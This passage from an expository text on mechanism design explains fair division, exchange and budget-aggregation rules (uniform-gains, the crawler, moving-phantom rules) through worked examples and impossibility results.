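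Moving shares by equal amounts from the most equal feasible split does not always give the most equal efficient division. Moulin describes three workers and two jobs, one of 6 hours and one of 5. Two workers can do only the 6-hour job, while the third can do both. The most equal feasible split is 3, 3 and 5 hours, because only the third worker can do the 5-hour job. Suppose the first two want 1 and 6 hours, and the third wants 11. In any efficient division, the first works 1 hour, leaving 10 for the others, so the most equal efficient division is 1, 5 and 5. The uniform-gains rule instead gives 1, 4 and 6, because it raises the other two workers' shares by 1 hour each, from 3 and 5. The choice between these divisions depends on whether the 5 hours that only the third worker can do should count when comparing shares.

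### Is there any other fair rule?

Sprumont's theorem characterizes the uniform rule when the total is the only restriction. Moulin extended it to the division of a fixed total under any limits that treat everyone alike, including the partners' cap, if the set of feasible lists is regular enough. The uniform-gains rule is then the only continuous rule that is efficient, treats people alike and prevents joint misreports. Moulin conjectured that this would still hold if the rule had to prevent only individual misreports, as in Sprumont's theorem.

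Sprumont's proof relies on efficiency putting everyone on the same side of their peak, so it does not apply to the four partners, who are on different sides. A rule might therefore give different shares to two partners with the same peak because one dislikes having too much and the other too little.

In November 2026 Chen proved Moulin's conjecture for two to six people, even without continuity, as long as the possible shares are bounded. For any number of people, the conjecture holds if each person's share depends on their own preference only through its peak, given the others' reports. Continuity and strategy-proofness together imply this condition. It is still open whether the conjecture holds without this condition for seven or more people.

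Chen's proof uses the fact that a strategy-proof rule clips each person's peak to an interval, just as it does in a common decision. If g(p) is the share a person gets by reporting the peak p while the other reports stay fixed, then for any reports ℓ ≤ p ≤ h,

g(p) = median{g(ℓ), p, g(h)}.

In the partners' case, the cap means nobody can hold fewer than 1 or more than 49 shares. If the partner who wants 35 reported 1 instead, the uniform-gains rule would give them 20. If they reported 49, it would give them 33. If they report honestly, they get the median of 20, 35 and 33, which is 33.

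It is therefore enough to know what a rule does when every partner reports 1 or 49, and then to add the reports in between one at a time, as in Chen's argument for the uniform rule. Partners with the same extreme report get equal shares. If another rule gave those who report 49 more than the uniform-gains rule does, it would have to give those who report 1 less. Everybody would then be better off, which is impossible because the uniform-gains rule is efficient. If it gave those who report 49 less, everybody would be worse off, so the other rule would be inefficient.

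### Where many fair rules remain

The rule is no longer unique when the total can vary. Moulin gives the example of offices that can each change their temperature from a default, with a cap on the total cost. Suppose a change costs the square of its size in degrees and the cap is 12. If two offices want to be 3 degrees warmer and one wants to be 3 degrees cooler, the uniform-gains rule changes each by 2 degrees. A variant that counts a degree of cooling as half a degree of gain warms two offices by about 1.4 degrees and cools the third by 2.8. It is also efficient, treats the offices alike and prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together. With three or more offices, there are infinitely many such rules.

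There are also many when people have different roles. Suppose two workers produce goods that a third person must process, so the third person's workload is the sum of the other two. The workers want workloads of 2 and 4, and the processor wants 10. Moulin describes several rules that treat the two workers alike:

| Rule | First worker | Second worker | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the total | 4 | 4 | 8 |
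| Each side can refuse to go beyond the benchmark | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Uniform gains | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

The benchmark in the last two rules is 3, 3 and 6. All three rules are efficient and strategy-proof, but they give the processor different amounts of power. Symmetry cannot determine how much power is fair, because nobody else has the processor's role.

The theorem also depends on each person caring about only one number, whereas a stretch of beach has a location as well as a length. Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, consider two people who prefer any stretch to a smaller part of it. If their possible preferences include three different points at which they would find the two sides equally good, no rule is efficient, envy-free and strategy-proof.

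### Exchanging things that people own

Moulin's theorem does not cover indivisible objects, because two allocations of them have no feasible average. Fair exchange is still possible when the objects lie on a line. Suppose four neighbours, A, B, C and D, own parking spaces 1 to 4 along a street. A and B want to park as close as possible to space 4, and C and D as close as possible to space 1.

Each neighbour must end up with one space, and nobody should get a space they like less than their own, a requirement called individual rationality. The standard rule for such problems is top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite space. At least one cycle always forms, and the people in it take the spaces they point to and leave. The others repeat the process with the remaining spaces. Here A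 and D swap, and then B and C swap.

In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that when people may rank the objects in any order, top trading cycles is the only efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule. Bade's *Matching with single-peaked preferences* (2018) shows that other rules also have these properties when preferences are single-peaked. Ma's result relies on people who would accept only one particular object in place of their own, and single-peakedness rules out some of these preferences. For example, if A owns space 1 and prefers space 4 to it, A must also prefer spaces 2 and 3 to space 1.

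Bade's own rule is the crawler. The organiser goes along the street from the lowest space and stops at the first person who does not want a higher space than the one they hold. This person takes their favourite remaining space and leaves. Everyone holding a space from the chosen one up to the vacated one then moves up one space.

Among the four neighbours, A and B want to go higher, so the organiser stops at C, who takes space 1. A moves up to space 2 and B to space 3. In the next round, the organiser stops at D, who takes space 2, and A and B move up to spaces 3 and 4. B wants to stay at 4, so A gets 3. The crawler is efficient because everyone who leaves takes their favourite among the remaining spaces, and it never hurts those who move up, because they wanted to go higher.

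Tamura and Hosseini (2022), in *The crawler*, prove that starting from the high end gives the same result as starting from the low end, so the choice of end favours no owner. They also show that if the group hands out unowned objects at random and then runs the crawler, each possible result is as likely as when people choose in a random order, so the exchange adds no bias to a fair draw.

### Honesty that is easy to recognise

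Unlike top trading cycles, the crawler is obviously strategy-proof, a stricter condition than strategy-proofness that Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. A rule meets this condition if the group can run it step by step so that, whenever someone could first depart from honesty, the worst result they could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best they could get by departing. People then don't need to work out what others might do to see that honesty is in their interest.

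To run the crawler this way, the organiser asks the holder of the lowest space to choose it or pass. If they pass, the next holder may choose any space up to their own or pass, and so on. After somebody chooses, the organiser starts again from the lowest remaining space. Suppose B holds space 2 and wants space 4. If B chooses now, B will get space 1 or 2. If B passes and continues honestly, B will get space 2, 3 or 4. B prefers space 2 to space 1, so passing cannot turn out worse than choosing.

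Bade shows that top trading cycles passes this test on a line only if there are fewer than four people. The step-by-step version of the uniform rule passes it for any number of people.

Many rules for common decisions are not obviously strategyproof. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, show that the median fails this test with three or more voters. If all the other voters report the same peak, the median is that peak, whatever the remaining voter reports. An honest voter could therefore get a bad outcome, while a dishonest one could get their favourite if the others all happened to report it. They prove that the unanimous rules that pass are combinations of choosing the lowest peak, choosing the highest peak and dictatorship.

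The uniform phantom rule fails for a similar reason. With three voters, someone who wants 0.9 may get 1/3 by saying so, if the others want 0, but could get 2/3 by falsely reporting 0, if the others want 1. Target rules pass because the organiser can ask each voter whether they want to go above or below the target. A voter who wants to go above it and says so will get the target or something closer to their peak, while any other answer rules out going above it. A group that insists on obvious honesty can therefore guarantee each individual a fair share by putting the target at 1/2, but cannot give groups a share in proportion to their size.

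The evidence is mixed on whether this simplicity helps in practice. Bade cites experiments by Li in which people understood such procedures better than other kinds, but in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the step-by-step uniform rule did no better than simultaneous reports.

The crawler limits the harm from misreporting. *The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) shows that, under the crawler, honest reporting gives everyone at least as good an object as any other equilibrium, and no equilibrium leaves anyone worse off than keeping their own object. The uniform rule is similar, and its worst equilibrium outcome is equal division. Under top trading cycles, by contrast, some people can do better in a dishonest equilibrium at the expense of others. Suppose three people own spaces 1, 2 and 3. The first two most want space 3, then space 2, while the third most wants space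 2, then space 1. If everyone is honest, the second and third people swap. In another equilibrium, the first and third swap instead, which is better for the first person and worse for the other two.

### Should a popular space earn its owner more?

Under top trading cycles, A gets space 4 because D wants A's space. Under the crawler, B gets space 4, although B's space is nobody's favourite. Liu and Zeng (2026), in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, regard the crawler's outcome as unfair. They hold that people who contribute objects that others want should do well in the exchange, a view they trace to Aristotle's idea of awards according to merit.

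They first set aside anyone who likes their own object best, and repeat this until everyone left wants to trade. Their conditions then apply when only two people own someone else's favourite, as A and D do here. The strongest condition requires that both owners get their favourites. A weaker one requires that at least one of them does, along with any owner whose object is everyone else's favourite. The weakest requires it only for an owner whose object is everyone else's favourite.

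| Neighbour | Own space | Favourite | Top trading cycles | Crawler | Designator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Top trading cycles meets the strongest condition. With four or more people, no efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule meets it. The crawler gives neither A nor D their favourite, so it meets only the weakest condition. Liu and Zeng's rule, the designator, meets the middle one. Under the designator, when C takes space 1, A inherits the space C gave up instead of moving up by one space, because C's favourite was A's space. A inherits again when D leaves and ends up with space 4.

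Liu and Zeng prove that even the weakest condition cannot be met unless preferences are single-peaked. Their result applies when the set of possible preferences includes two opposite rankings and any two objects are connected by a chain of objects in which each neighbouring pair can be somebody's first and second choices, in either order.

Three people who own objects 1, 2 and 3 illustrate the problem. Suppose the first person may rank the objects 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1. The second may rank them 1, 3, 2, which is not single-peaked, or 3, 2, 1. The third may rank them 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1. Somebody has to answer first, and each of them could regret being honest:

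- If the first person wants object 2 and says so, they may have to keep object 1, because the other two swap. By asking for object 3, they might get it.
- If the second wants object 1, they may have to keep object 2, because the first and third swap. By asking for object 3, they might get it.
- If the third wants object 1, they may have to keep object 3, because the first and second swap. By asking for object 2, they might get it.

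Fairness matters to this result. Liu and Zeng show that, without it, the crawler can remain obviously strategy-proof for some sets of preferences that are not all single-peaked.

How much the result should worry a group depends on why some objects are popular. A worker may have earned a sought-after shift through years of service, and then it seems fair for the worker to get a good one in exchange. But a parking space may be popular only because of where its owner lives. The owner then has no strong claim to a better exchange than B, and the crawler's simplicity seems more important than the reward the owner misses.

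## Deciding several quantities at once

A town that has voted on its park usually has to decide about a library and a swimming pool too. The simplest method is to take the median for each separately. This works if preferences meet a strict condition, but it can give a result nobody likes, and it fails when the projects share a budget.

### One median per quantity

Suppose the town chooses a size from 0 to 1 for each project. A preference over combinations of sizes is multidimensional single-peaked if it has one favourite combination, the peak, and the person prefers x to y whenever x lies between the peak and y on every dimension. Someone who wants a park of 0.5 and a library of 0.2 must prefer (0.6, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.3), but may rank (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4) either way.

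For these preferences, taking the median on each dimension is strategy-proof. With the other ballots fixed, a voter can move the park size within one interval and the library size within another, so the reachable combinations form a box. An honest ballot produces the point in the box closest to the voter's peak on both dimensions. That point lies between the peak and every other point in the box on both dimensions, so the voter likes it best.

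The result can still be inefficient. Suppose three residents each want a different one of three projects at full size and nothing of the other two. The median for every project is 0, so the town builds nothing, which leaves each resident at distance 1 from their peak. If residents prefer outcomes closer to their peaks in straight-line distance, all three would be better off with a third of each project, which is 0.82 from each peak.

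A preference is separable if a person's ranking of the sizes of one project does not depend on the sizes of the others. Border and Jordan proved in 1983 that if all preferences are separable and the quantities have no upper or lower limit, a unanimous and strategy-proof rule must decide each quantity from the voters' peaks on that quantity alone. A town may use different phantoms for the park and the library, but it can't trade one project off against the other.

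Without separability, even this freedom disappears. Suppose a resident wants 0.5 for the park and 0.5 for the library, but cares most that the two add up to 1. The other two residents want (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 1). If each amount is set by the median report, the park gets 0.8 whatever the first resident reports, and the library gets exactly what the first resident reports. An honest report of 0.5 for the library brings the total to 1.3, so the resident does better by reporting something closer to 0.2.

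Border and Jordan proved that dictatorships are the only unanimous rules that avoid such problems. This holds even if all preferences are quadratic, meaning that in two dimensions the combinations a person likes equally well form an ellipse around the peak. If the ellipse is tilted, the preferences are not separable. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) describes a related theorem by Lin Zhou for convex sets of options, such as the possible divisions of a budget. If voters may have any quadratic preferences, a strategy-proof rule whose outcomes vary in two or more dimensions must be a dictatorship. Any fair rule for several quantities therefore relies on an assumption about how voters compare combinations.

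### Three projects, one budget

When the projects share a budget, the medians may not add up to it. If three residents each want to spend all the money on a different one of three projects, every median is 0 and the town spends nothing. If each wants to split the money equally between a different pair of the projects, every median is 1/2 and the town spends 150% of its budget. Scaling the medians to fit the budget, as Puppe and Rollmann did in their experiment, gives voters a reason to misreport.

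Most research on this problem assumes that each voter names an ideal split and wants the outcome to be as close to it as possible, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all projects. If a voter wants (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the outcome is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Each misplaced dollar counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so the largest possible distance is 2. With two projects the problem is one-dimensional, and the uniform phantom rule solves it.

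Freeman and colleagues extended phantoms to more projects by letting them move. Their moving-phantom rules work as follows for n voters:

1. Every project has the same n+1 phantoms, which all start at 0.
2. The phantoms rise continuously, each on a schedule fixed before the vote.
3. At every moment, the rule calculates the median of the n ballots and the n+1 phantoms for each project.
4. When the medians add up to the whole budget, the phantoms stop, and each project receives its median.

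The phantoms always reach such a moment. At the start every median is 0, because n+1 of the 2n+1 numbers are 0. If all the phantoms rose to 1, every median would be 1 and the total would exceed the budget of 1. The medians rise without jumps, so their total must equal 1 at some point. They also never fall, so if the total stays at 1 for a while, each median stays the same.

Independent Markets, the best-known proportional rule of this kind, keeps its phantoms evenly spaced as they rise. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three voters want (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The numbers in each triple could be the shares for the park, the library and the pool.

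| Phantoms | Park | Library | Pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The phantoms stop at the second line, and the outcome is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

### Why misreporting does not help

Freeman and colleagues prove that voters cannot manipulate the rule, even though each ballot affects where the phantoms stop. They consider the effect of a false ballot in two steps.

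In the first step, the phantoms stay where they were. An ordinary phantom rule then decides each project, so a false ballot can only move a project's median away from the voter's ideal. In the second step, the phantoms move up or down until the medians add up to 1 again. This may bring some medians closer to the voter's ideal, but the total correction is no larger than the total movement in the first step, so it can at most cancel the harm.

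Suppose the first resident, who wants (0, 0.5, 0.5), claims to want only the pool. With the phantoms still at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the library's median drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and the others don't change. The medians now sum to 0.8, so the phantoms rise until they sum to 1, which gives the outcome (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The resident's distance from the outcome grows from 0.8 to 1.

The argument depends on adding up the absolute differences between the outcome and what a resident wants. Suppose two residents want (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Independent Markets returns (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If the first resident reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead, the outcome is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The first resident's differences add up to 0.2 either way, but the sum of their squares falls from 0.02 to 0.015. A resident who minds one large difference more than several small ones would gain by lying.

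### Total welfare or proportional shares

One moving-phantom rule minimises the voters' total distance from the outcome. Each of its phantoms rises from 0 to 1 before the next one starts. For the three residents it returns (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Other splits, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), have the same total distance, and the rule picks the most equal of those tied.

This rule is efficient but, like the median, not proportional. If six voters want only the park, three only the library and one only the pool, the park gets the whole budget instead of 60%. As under the median, a single voter can also shift the whole budget when opinion is evenly split. By contrast, Freeman and colleagues find that one voter's influence under Independent Markets approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

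A moving-phantom rule is proportional exactly when its phantoms can reach the positions 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 at the same moment. Independent Markets meets this condition, and Freeman and colleagues show that its outcome also arises from a voting game. Each voter receives one credit per project and may spend any part of it on that project. The town then divides its budget in proportion to the credits each project receives. In the example, the residents spend (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The projects receive 2, 2 and 1 credits, so the division is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and no resident can do better by spending differently. Strategic voters in this game produce the Independent Markets outcome, just as they produce the uniform phantom outcome under the average rule with two projects.

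Proportionality guarantees voters a fair share only when every voter wants to give the whole budget to a single project. Suppose nine of ten voters want to spend everything on the park, and the tenth wants to divide the budget equally among 99 small projects. Independent Markets gives the park only 1/12 of the money. Because the tenth voter gives something to each small project, each one gets a small median, and together these medians take up the other 11/12. Freeman and Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin, in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023), prove that with n voters and enough projects, the rule can give a project less than the average ballot does by almost (n−1)/n of the budget.

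Other proportional rules do much better here. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin's Ladder rule moves all its phantoms at the same speed but starts each one only when the one before it has reached 1/n. UtilProp, from *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, moves its phantoms one at a time, like the welfare-maximising rule, but stops the first at 1, the second at (n−1)/n, the third at (n−2)/n and so on.

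| Rule | Three residents: park, library, pool | Nine voters against one: park |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ballots | 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 | 90% |
| Welfare-maximising rule | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 100% |
| UtilProp | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 90% |
| Ladder | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 80% |
| Independent Markets | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 8% |

*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* defines a voter's utility as the amount of money that goes where they want it, and proves that no proportional moving-phantom rule gives higher total welfare than UtilProp on any set of ballots. Ladder also never gives lower total welfare than Independent Markets. For a town with many small projects, UtilProp or Ladder is a better choice than Independent Markets.

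Proportional rules can lose more total utility as the number of projects grows. Suppose 10 of 100 voters want only the park and the other 90 each want a different project. A proportional rule gives the park 10% and every other project 1%, for a total utility of 1.9. Spending everything on the park would give 10, more than five times as much. With m projects, the worst-case ratio for proportional rules is (√m+1)/2, which UtilProp achieves. The ratio is about 1.21 for two projects, the same as under the uniform phantom rule, 2 for nine projects and 5.5 for a hundred. The loss looks less alarming given that the higher total in the example comes from giving 90 of the 100 voters nothing.

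### Which properties conflict

With two projects, the uniform phantom rule is efficient, strategy-proof and proportional. Freeman and colleagues found that no moving-phantom rule has all three properties when there are at least n² projects, because the only efficient one is then the welfare-maximising rule, which is not proportional.

Independent Markets can be inefficient. If two voters want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). UtilProp can also be inefficient, though less obviously. If three voters want (1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it returns (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Moving 1/12 of the budget from the first project to the second would help the second voter and leave the others as far from their ideals as before.

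Brandt and colleagues prove that no rule of any kind is efficient, strategy-proof and proportional when there are at least three voters and at least three projects. The proof for three voters uses a few sets of ballots, and in all of them the second voter, B, wants only the library. The table lists the outcomes that the three properties require.

| Case | A wants (park, library, pool) | C wants (park, library, pool) | Forced outcome |
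|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | none |

Proportionality determines the outcomes in cases 1 and 2. In case 3, A could submit the ballot from case 2, so the outcome when A votes honestly must be at most 2/3 away from A's ideal, which limits the pool to 1/3. The library can't get more than 2/3, because otherwise A in case 2 would gain by submitting the ballot from case 3. Efficiency then rules out any spending on the park, because moving that money to the library would help B and hurt nobody.

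In case 4, A could submit the ballot from case 1, so the pool gets at most 1/3 and the park at least 1/6. The library must get at least 1/2, again by efficiency. Any such outcome other than (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) would be less than 2/3 away from what A wants in case 3, so A would gain in that case by submitting the ballot from case 4. Case 5 follows in the same way, with A and C swapped.

Case 6 has no solution. A could submit the ballot from case 5 and get an outcome 1/3 away, so the honest outcome must give the pool at most 1/6. C could submit the ballot from case 4 and get an outcome 1/3 away, so the honest outcome must give the pool at least 1/3.

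Any two of the three properties are compatible. The welfare-maximising rule is efficient and strategy-proof, Independent Markets is strategy-proof and proportional, and a version of the Nash rule is efficient and proportional. With only two voters, a moving-phantom rule can have all three.

The same conflict arises if voters care only about the largest difference on any project. But Brandt and colleagues find that it can be avoided if a voter's utility is the smallest fraction of their ideal amount that any project receives. This measure suits cases where every project needs a share. If a conference organiser wants to give three countries 10%, 40% and 50% of the speaking time, the split 0%, 45%, 55% is close in distance but gives the first country no time.

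With these preferences, the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the voters' utilities, is efficient and proportional, and it gives every group a say in proportion to its size. No group can gain by misreporting together. For the voters who want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rule returns (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which gives each voter 5/6 of what they want on the project where they fall furthest short. However, the assumption about preferences is also extreme, because a resident who wants 1% for the pool would be as unhappy with a budget that skips the pool as with one that skips everything they want.

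### How close to the average?

Proportionality requires little for most ballots, so a town might want a stronger standard. The average of the ballots is a natural one, since it lets each voter allocate 1/n of the budget. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), Ioannis Caragiannis, George Christodoulou and Nicos Protopapas measured how far the outcome of a strategy-proof rule can be from the average in the worst case.

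With two projects, the uniform phantom rule is never more than 1/2 away from the average vote on the 0-to-2 scale. With three, Independent Markets can be at least 0.6862 away. In one example, 58.6% of the voters want everything to go to the park, and the rest want (0.414, 0.293, 0.293). The average is about (0.757, 0.121, 0.121), but Independent Markets returns exactly what the minority wants. With three projects, the moving-phantom rule Piecewise Uniform is never more than about 2/3 away, and Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved a bound of exactly 2/3 for the Ladder rule.

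Caragiannis and his co-authors had also shown that no moving-phantom rule can guarantee less than 1−1/m for m projects, which is 2/3 for three. Their lower bound for all strategy-proof rules was only 1/2, so a strategy-proof rule that was not a moving-phantom rule might have done better. At the time, nobody knew whether any such rule could treat voters alike, treat projects alike and respond continuously to the ballots.

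de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found some. One starts with a moving-phantom rule that gives each project the highest amount any voter wants for it or a common limit, whichever is lower. If a project then gets more than half the budget, the rule cuts it to half and shares the excess equally among the others. This is strategy-proof but not sensible. If every voter wants (0.8, 0.2, 0), the outcome is (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). For the special case of two voters and three projects, they also found a new rule that does respect unanimity.

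De Berg and colleagues prove that the limit of 1−1/m applies to every strategy-proof rule that is continuous and treats all voters alike and all projects alike, so these discoveries can't lead to outcomes fairer than that limit. By this measure, Ladder is the best possible such rule for three projects, and Piecewise Uniform almost matches it. For four or more projects, a gap remains between the limit and what the known rules achieve. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on the moving-phantom rules to handle budgets that come in whole units, such as teaching posts.

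### Letting each voter pay for what they want

The average may spend a voter's share on a project that already receives more than the voter wants. As an alternative standard, *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* calls a split decomposable if the town can divide the budget into n equal parts, one per voter, so that each voter's part goes only to projects that receive no more than the voter wants. If each voter controlled their own part, nobody would want to move it. Decomposability implies proportionality, and it restricts the outcome for every set of ballots.

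No decomposable rule that treats projects alike is strategy-proof. Suppose one resident wants to divide the budget among a park, a library and a pool as (1/2, 1/2, 0), and another wants (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The park and the library must get equal amounts because each resident wants the same amount for both. If each got more than 1/3, the second resident could pay for neither and would have to put their half of the budget into the pool, which is more than they want there. If each got less than 1/3, the pool would get more than either resident wants, so nobody could pay for it. The outcome must therefore be equal thirds, which is 2/3 away from the first resident's ideal.

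If the first resident reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24) instead, the same reasoning shows that the outcome must be exactly that report. It is only 7/12 away from the resident's true ideal, so the resident gains by lying. This result depends on the requirement to treat projects alike, because for two voters and three projects there is a decomposable and strategy-proof rule that doesn't meet it.

A town that trusts its voters to report their preferences honestly can use the GreedyDecomp rule, which gives up strategy-proofness for the stronger guarantee of decomposability. Its worst-case welfare loss, as a function of the number of voters, is the same as UtilProp's.

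### Sharing out several goods

Private shares raise a similar problem when people care about more than one good. Suppose three workers have to cover 12 hours of cleaning and 15 hours of cooking. Their peaks are 2, 4 and 8 hours of cleaning, and 2, 7 and 4 hours of cooking. Applying the uniform rule to each job separately gives them 2, 4 and 6 hours of cleaning, because their peaks add up to more than 12, and 4, 7 and 4 hours of cooking, because their peaks add up to less than 15.

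This multidimensional uniform rule is strategy-proof for multidimensional single-peaked preferences, because each worker again gets the point nearest to their peak from a box of possible shares. It is also envy-free, because each of the three workers gets the combination they like best among all those with at most 6 hours of cleaning and at least 4 hours of cooking.

However, the rule doesn't allow trades between goods. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (Bonifacio, 2025) gives an example with two people who share 18 units of one good and 12 of another. Their peaks are (13.5, 9) and (12, 10.5), so both want more than half of each good, and the rule gives each of them (9, 6). Both would be better off if the first got (7.5, 7.5) and the second got the remaining (10.5, 4.5). They could get this division by falsely reporting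 those bundles as their peaks, so the rule doesn't prevent joint misreports.

Bonifacio shows that no rule for deciding several quantities at once can be efficient and strategy-proof while treating people with the same preferences equally. Pablo Amorós had already shown in 2002 that with two people, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship.

Bonifacio therefore asks whether some other strategy-proof rule is at least as good for everyone in every case. For the uniform rule, there is none if each person's share can depend on their own preference only through its peak. This restriction weakens the result. In the example, determining that the trade helps both people requires information about how they value one good against the other, which their peaks don't provide.

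Many unfair rules pass the same test, including a queue for each good. To single out the uniform rule, Bonifacio adds equal treatment and applies replacement monotonicity, the condition used to characterize the sequential allotment rules, to each good. He acknowledges that replacement monotonicity is strong and hard to interpret economically here. It is still unknown whether the result holds without it for three or more people.
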